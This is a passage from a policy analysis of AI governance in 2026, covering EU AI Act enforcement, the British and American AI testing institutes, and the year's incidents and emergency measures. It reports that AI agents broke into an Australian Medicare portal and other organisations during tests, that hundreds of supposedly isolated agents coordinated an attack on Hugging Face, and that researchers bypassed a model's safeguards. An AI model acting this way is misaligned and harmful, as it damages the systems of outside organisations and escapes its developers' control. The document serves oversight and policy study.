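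Speaking to journalists in Lisbon in November, Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

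Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the models escaped during tests. A formal case would have to settle the question. But KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment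 during internal research. It may also matter whether the same models were already on sale in Europe, which the Commission declined to discuss in September.

This dispute matters beyond the two companies because a developer that uses a powerful model internally to build its successor may not sell that model for months, or at all. If the exemption covers such work, the Commission would have the least authority over recursive self-improvement, the activity most likely to outpace regulators.

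Politics may also restrain enforcement. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies, and Bloomberg expects investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions further. Within the EU, Voss complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups asked the Commission to be ready to escalate from evaluations to fines and market removal. They also asked it to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, since the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

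The office has started to build some of that capacity. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. The Commission is also preparing secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If these environments work, the office will depend less on the companies' own accounts than it did in its first months.

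### The Omnibus of July 2026

The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The package did not delay the enforcement that the Commission was preparing against providers of general-purpose models. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026.

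Critics see the postponement as a retreat under economic and political pressure, made once the rules were about to cost companies money. A New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, called the Act a cautionary tale. It found that fears about Europe's competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

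The Omnibus's recitals, which set out its reasons, give a more practical explanation. Technical standards were late, and so were some of the national authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). Standards turn a general duty to manage risk into steps that an engineer can follow and an inspector can check. Without them, companies would have faced fines for not meeting requirements that nobody had spelled out. Some countries would also have had no authority ready to enforce the rules.

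The two readings are compatible. The rules were not ready in August 2026, so some delay was reasonable. But governments had known the date for two years, and competitiveness worries help explain why the preparations lagged. The sixteen-month delay could also leave many high-risk systems exempt for years, because the duties generally don't apply to a system put on sale before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Legislators did at least set fixed dates instead of tying the duties to the arrival of standards, which makes it harder to assume another extension.

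The episode supports Winter and Bullock's premise about lead time. The EU could write a duty into law sooner than it could produce the standards and authorities needed to apply it. Amending the Act was fairly quick, although the Centre for Future Generations had expected it to be difficult. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and they took effect eight months later. However, governments and companies rarely object to getting more time, and an amendment that added duties would probably meet more resistance.

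### What the early start achieved

Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* (July 2025) that EU legislators repeatedly wrote rules for the AI of the day, which soon changed. They first regulated finished systems, just before general-purpose models became the centre of the field. Then they added a training-compute threshold and pre-release duties. By then, developers were improving models by using more computing power to run them, and were releasing frequent updates. The code of practice had to adjust the rules again. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively. He also doubts that rules triggered by a given level of capability would work, because developers could train models to score below it.

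Leicht's criticism applies well to the high-risk categories and the computing threshold, but less to most of the chapter on general-purpose models. Much of that chapter and its code consists of measures he supports, such as reporting duties, safety protocols, outside testing and whistleblower protection, because they remain useful whichever technical approach wins. The disputed exemption for testing is a better example of the problem he describes. Product safety law mostly takes effect when a product goes on sale. That made sense when the danger lay in what customers did with the product, but the incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests.

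The argument for starting early is that waiting would have delayed enforcement by months or years. The Act took 63 months to go from proposal to enforcement. If the EU had waited for the Hugging Face attack and then worked at the same pace, its powers would have arrived in October 2031. Even an emergency law passed as fast as the Omnibus would not have applied until March 2027, and the Commission would have had to recruit its specialists from scratch. Instead, an existing office sent the companies questions with a legal basis about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. After two years of preparation there were still only about 40 safety staff, which suggests that a late start would have been slow even with ample political will.

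So far the Commission has used only its mildest powers. As of early December 2026 it had not announced an evaluation, a recall or a fine under the chapter on general-purpose models. If it opens proceedings and the courts accept that Article 55 covers risks from internal testing, the Act will apply to frontier developers before their models go on sale. If the courts disagree, the EU will have to amend the Act again to cover those risks. If that took eight months, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would quadruple in the meantime at the rate reported in 2026.

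## The British and American AI testing institutes since 2023

The EU gave its AI Office strong legal powers but few specialists. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an institute of technical experts to test advanced AI models, but gave it no power to make companies cooperate. The two institutes started at the same time with similar tasks, so comparing them shows how a government's expertise can grow or shrink. By late 2026, the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had been promised much more money. The American one had a small fraction of the British institute's funding, no permanent head, and officials who reported informally to the White House.

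### Founding, names and missions

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the international AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, building on a taskforce from earlier in 2023. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, set up the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's executive order on AI (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). Neither government passed a law to create its institute. That let both institutes start quickly, but it also left later governments free to reshape them without new legislation.

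President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the American institute survived as part of NIST. Both governments then renamed their institutes and changed their missions. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, it would work with the national security agencies and focus on the most serious risks rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main role stayed more or less the same, because it would still evaluate models, look for vulnerabilities and work with companies under voluntary agreements.

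The new American mission added a promotional side. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, the centre's tasks include serving as industry's main point of contact in the government and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objects that the original institute was supposed to work with universities and civil society as well as companies. She adds that this was a struggle from the start. At the institute's first workshop, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which it later turned into one on safety and security. The centre's mixed duties resemble those of the Atomic Energy Commission, although the centre licenses nothing and so has much less power to misuse.

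The American centre changed its name again around the end of September 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and had told federal agencies to use it, according to the tabloid site RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an existing web page, had the new wording by 30 September. This time the mission hardly changed. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

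### What an evaluation involves

In a pre-deployment evaluation, an institute tries to establish what a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold, before the public can use it. The institute and the developer first agree on access. Evaluators then choose tasks that represent a danger, such as exploiting flaws in software or answering questions that would help someone make a biological weapon. They run the model on these tasks repeatedly and score how far it gets. Separately, they try to make the model do things its safeguards should prevent. The developer receives the results and decides whether to fix anything, delay the release or go ahead.

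The two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI (2026) published the assessment on 23 July, a week after the model's developer released it and shortly before the developer planned to let anyone download it. One test used a cyber range, a simulated company network for the model to attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

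Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 45%, and seven in ten with 35% to 93%. More attempts would narrow these intervals, but each one can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so running more can be expensive. The test range also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately included a route for the attack. A model that completes the attack could probably break into a small, weakly defended network if someone directed it to and gave it a way in, but the test is weaker evidence about well-defended networks.

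The evaluators compare models over time by combining results from many tasks on a single scale, where a lead of *D* points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(*D*/400). If one model solves half of the tasks at some level of difficulty, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91% of them.

Governments can use results on this scale to estimate how much time they have to prepare. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the best American models by about eight months overall. The gap can be smaller for a particular danger. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, an American model from February. GLM-5.2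 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without its safeguards. A government that started preparing when it first saw these capabilities in a closed American model would have had about four months, and passing laws or building specialist teams usually takes much longer.

Agents, which carry out many steps without human prompting, are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can get that right and still make a serious mistake along the way, so evaluators have to look at every step. They also have to check that the model didn't cheat. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* mentions a December 2025 write-up, based partly on the centre's own experience, on how models can cheat on such tests. Both problems make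 each evaluation more work, even if the number of models stays the same.

### Why access depends on consent

Neither institute can require a developer to hand over a model. Evaluators can download an open-weight model without permission, but a closed model runs on its developer's computers. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the evaluators also wanted versions of the American models with the system-level safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. Only the developers could provide those versions. Even with Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

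The American institute signed its first access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Later that year, it and the British institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In the Claude test, the American evaluators got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to submit advanced models voluntarily up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 22 days after that model's release, so 30 days should be enough for a similar examination, but the "up to" wording allows companies to offer far less time.

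Developers have reasons to agree to testing, since they get it from experts who can draw on classified knowledge and can tell customers and politicians about it. OpenAI has asked the US government to give the American centre more resources and responsibilities. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, welcomed more money for UK AISI, saying it had requested this. However, developers give up little by supporting the institutes as long as they can decline a test or ignore the result, so their support doesn't show how they would treat an institute that could block a release.

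The companies can also turn to private evaluation firms, which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting. A company can limit such a firm's access or stop using it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, told the Associated Press that this leaves the mission of government testers unclear. One answer is that a government body can test several companies' models in the same way and does not need their fees, although it still needs their permission if it has no guaranteed access.

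### Money, staff and pay

In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the American centre's funding for the year at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. According to the article, the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. An Associated Press report of 8 November, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026) and in full by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, counted only the $10 million from Congress and put it at about one-eighth of the British budget. The two comparisons imply similar British budgets, of just under $90 million and about $80 million.

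| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own; part of NIST |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Annual funding in 2026 | About $80–90 million | $10 million from Congress, about $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | Less than a third of the British total |
| Leadership | Interim director since September 2025 | Acting director, who also heads NIST |
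| Latest move on funding | Extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | House committee backed $20 million a year in June 2026 |

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the American centre's appropriation stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026. Including the loan, its funding rose by half over that time. If its work doubled, which would be slow by the standards of AI, its funding relative to that work fell by a quarter.

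The British institute, UK AISI, has grown from over 30 technical staff, the figure on an older page of its website, to over 100. It also runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 the project and its partners had £27 million and were funding 60 projects. That sum is more than twice the American centre's entire annual funding from Congress.

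In its October 2026 Budget, the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't specify a period. Even if spread over four years, the increase would be £30 million a year, more than three times the American appropriation. The Budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports.

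Even with funding, the institutes find it hard to hire staff because private companies pay more. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract them for "tours of duty", or temporary spells in government. The British institute says its special structure lets it operate like a startup inside the government. It also advertises its influence to recruits. UK AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), a job advertisement from August, mentions direct lines to the prime minister's office.

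Both institutes hire from the companies whose models they test. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and other leaders there came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at the American centre, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Hiring these people is probably the quickest way to understand the models, but some of them may return to the industry or hesitate to criticise former colleagues. But the government employs them while they do the testing, unlike the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA.

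The British institute has more than twice as many technical staff as the EU's whole AI safety unit, but only the EU unit can use fines to enforce its requests for information.

### What the British institute gained from its size

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the British institute, which has the larger team, found more vulnerabilities than the American centre. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that the American centre found. Both companies are among the world's best-funded AI developers and had already tested the models themselves, so a government with enough specialists can find problems in a frontier model that its developer missed.

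The comparison is limited because companies choose what to put in their documents. The American centre continued testing models internally in 2026, and it may have found problems that neither it nor the companies made public. The joint work on Kimi K3 shows that the two teams can use the same methods.

The cyber range results are also a useful warning. Four publicly released closed models could already complete an attack on a simulated company network without human help, at least with their safeguards off. In ExploitBench, a more demanding test, a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The strongest models took full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Officials who had these figures could see both how dangerous the best models were and how far behind the most capable Chinese open-weight models still were.

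The British institute's findings also seem to reach people who can use them. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber defence, and contributes to regulators' work. Leung advises the prime minister on AI. The American centre had less influence in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Its staff had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the decision.

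### The American centre's year of setbacks

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Governments need people from frontier developers because few others have the expertise, but that background may be why Burns lost the job. Chris Fall then led the centre for a few months before resigning, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director.

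The British institute has also lacked a permanent director for over a year. Adam Beaumont, its interim director since September 2025, is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The main difference between the two bodies is that nobody has stopped the British institute from working or publishing.

In 2026 the US government restricted what the American centre could say publicly. In May the centre announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and the White House then told it to take the announcement down. In early June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing assessments of models while they implemented the new executive order. Under that order, the Treasury and two security agencies were to create a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. A Republican senator pointed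 out in a letter (Budd, 2026) that the director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

The centre stopped publishing in June but resumed for a few weeks in the summer. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later, with an update on 12 August. By the autumn the centre had apparently stopped publishing again. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that it no longer published its research, and in late November its own page still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news.

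Both summer reports were about Chinese models, as were the centre's assessments of DeepSeek, including the one in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Such reports are useful to customers and suit an administration that wants American companies to win. The public learns much less from them about the American models whose hacking abilities had alarmed the White House.

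Secrecy has a reasonable defence. A detailed account of what a model can attack might help an attacker, and the National Security Agency knows more about cyberattacks than a small civilian office does. Budd accepted this but still asked for the centre to publish where possible, because outside researchers build on its results. Nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had understood a danger and ignored it if the process were classified, though such a process may produce good evaluations.

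### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. In November two former officials told the Associated Press of a looser arrangement, in which the centre's staff reported informally to a White House office.

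Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The British case gives the second view some support, because UK AISI's direct lines to the prime minister are part of its strength. But it matters more that an institute can still report unwelcome results, and the American centre's 2026 record on this is not encouraging.

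Outsiders have also had trouble learning how the new testing arrangements work. By August the White House had met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework but had not said publicly what was in it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft went to the frontier developers for comment in July. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. In 1972 the threat of a similar lawsuit was enough to make public the Atomic Energy Commission's internal doubts about reactor cooling.

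### Bills to fund and codify the centre

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the most ambitious plan, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST, though not out of the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. By July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

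One such part, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but a House rule capped its funding in the bill at $20 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for the larger sum and withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, whereas Transformer's sources say the rule prevented such amendments from being formally introduced. The bill would also require a study of moving the centre out of the Commerce Department. Some legislators have considered the departments of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety.

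A law would make the centre harder to abolish and might reassure recruits. It would not necessarily protect the centre's independence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a statute since 1974, but the White House still dismissed one of its commissioners in 2025. According to Transformer, the bill would mostly let the centre continue its current work with more institutional security, leaving access to models voluntary.

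Obernolte and Trahan also wrote the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on advanced AI. After the Hugging Face attack, a Democratic colleague wanted the committee to take up the bill in September with new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). At the end of November, Trahan was still rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

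### Small teams and sudden budgets

The American centre's team is small but may still be good. Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Before the June halt, NIST listed guidance from the centre on the statistics of model evaluations and on monitoring models after release, along with an agreement to help the government test AI before buying it. Such a team is valuable because a government can expand an existing team much faster than it can start one. But the centre has lost people, and experts whose advice goes unused have less reason to stay for government pay.

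Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects funding to come in bursts. He told Transformer that there might be no action for a while, until something frightening created sudden interest in strengthening the centre. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 soon tested this prediction. Britain pledged the extra £120 million about three months later, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to growing concern after those incidents. The incidents were probably not the only cause, since the industry had also been asking for the money.

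In the United States, Kratsios responded to the same incidents with supportive words within days, but the centre's appropriation was still $10 million in November. Four months is a short time for Congress, and the Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 may be more generous. Even so, the United States had mostly responded to that year's alarms by moving decisions about AI towards the White House and the security agencies. In Britain a scare brought the institute more money, but a scare can also give other officials a reason to take over an institute's work.

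## The AI incidents and emergency measures of 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models for almost three weeks and persuaded OpenAI to delay one of its own, because officials feared that attackers would misuse them. Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. After these incidents became public, the government relied mainly on a voluntary agreement with the companies and a task force.

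### What governments knew and when

On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The agent reached non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

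The Australian government did not notice the breach of its Medicare portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's account, reports that OpenAI found its agent's activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face attack. In early September Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who by Marles's account did not mention the breach. On 10 September OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

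The government first questioned OpenAI 96 days after the access. OpenAI did not know about the access for roughly the first 58 days, then took about 26 more to tell anyone in Australia, and Services Australia took another 12 to reply. Most of the delay was observational lag, in which authorities find out late. More staff at Services Australia would have shortened only the last 12 days. To shorten the rest, the government would have had to detect the access itself or require OpenAI to report it quickly. OpenAI later said that it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

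The government acted within days of understanding what had happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He set up a forensic investigation, with help from the Signals Directorate, and a taskforce to review how the government handles cyber incidents that involve AI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The investigators also had to find out why government systems had missed the access. The responsible minister asked officials to move the old portal's data to a better-protected site. Marles called the impact relatively minor, but the agent had entered a government system without permission, and the government learned of it only because the developer checked its own records.

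OpenAI might not have investigated when it did without the attack on Hugging Face. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cyber evaluation. Because Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, governments could learn of it before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. BOL News also names Google among the companies whose recent tests raised doubts about whether existing safeguards can prevent unauthorised actions.

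| Incident | When it happened | Who found or disclosed it | Who investigated | When a government learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in mid-August | OpenAI, then an Australian taskforce and the Signals Directorate | OpenAI's email of 10 September, which staff read the next day |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | From the disclosure of 16 July at the latest |
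| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, which disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Anthropic | From the disclosure of 30 July at the latest |

The outside reports on the Hugging Face attack came from private evaluators rather than public investigators. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published theirs on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These are the most useful public facts about the incident. However, a private evaluator can examine only what the developer agrees to show, and it has no power to question staff or compare one company's incidents with another's. By contrast, American officials have had legal authority to investigate aircraft accidents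 since 1926.

European officials knew little more, despite the AI Act's reporting duty, since the Commission learned of some incidents from the press. All three governments were therefore poorly informed, as each depended on a company being willing to disclose an incident or on a victim noticing it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the first American measure of the summer, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, before any of these disclosures (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Most of the order concerns cyber defence. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the government's own systems and required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

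For frontier models, the order gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of cyber capabilities and the voluntary scheme under which developers can offer the government early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director must first consult several named officials. These don't include the head of NIST, the American testing institute's parent body, though NIST has a say in designing the scheme. The order thus gave most weight to the NSA's expertise in cyberattacks. Only cyber capabilities determine whether a model is covered, so the order left out other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

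Trump's order cites no specific statute, only his authority under the Constitution and US law. Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report to the government, but Trump's order requires nothing of them. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

An earlier draft went further, but people close to the industry helped to stop it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several technology executives had objected. Trump said only that he "didn't like certain aspects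 of it".

The order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The Medicare access happened sixteen days after Trump signed it. This priority suits cases where a criminal directs an agent at a target, but it fits the Medicare case poorly because OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

The remaining scheme was voluntary, and in August the White House had still not published its terms. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes one writer who thought that the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead" because it was not binding. Within ten days, the administration had also used a binding power.

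### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, which let them use it to identify software vulnerabilities. The government became aware of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

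At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

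The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. They also let the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

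Rozenshtein calls the legal theory plausible but sees a weakness. Export law fits a model's weights best. These are the numbers that make up the model, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. But the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so ordinary users never receive the weights. The law may also cover some of the model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, but it is much less clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Anthropic complied and the government soon withdrew the letter, so the question stayed open.

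The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not specify the national security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

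Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result and chose the tests. But most of the models it named were available to outsiders who wanted to repeat the tests, while the government published nothing that would let anyone check its claim.

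It is also unclear what technical advice the decision rested on. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the American testing institute, according to S&P Global (2026).

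That answer is hard to reconcile with two other statements. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited the bureau's own evaluation of the risk that the models might reach the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). CAISI could have settled the matter by publishing its findings, but the White House had told it in early June to stop publishing assessments.

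The missing evidence was more damaging because it fed suspicion of a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. This does not prove that officials acted out of hostility, since Amazon's finding was real and Amazon had strong reasons to want Anthropic to succeed. But hostility would have been much harder to allege if the rule had applied to every developer.

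Talks on 15 June ended without agreement. Staff from CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director took part, and Lutnick dialled in from a summit in France (The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*). On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and Lutnick wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

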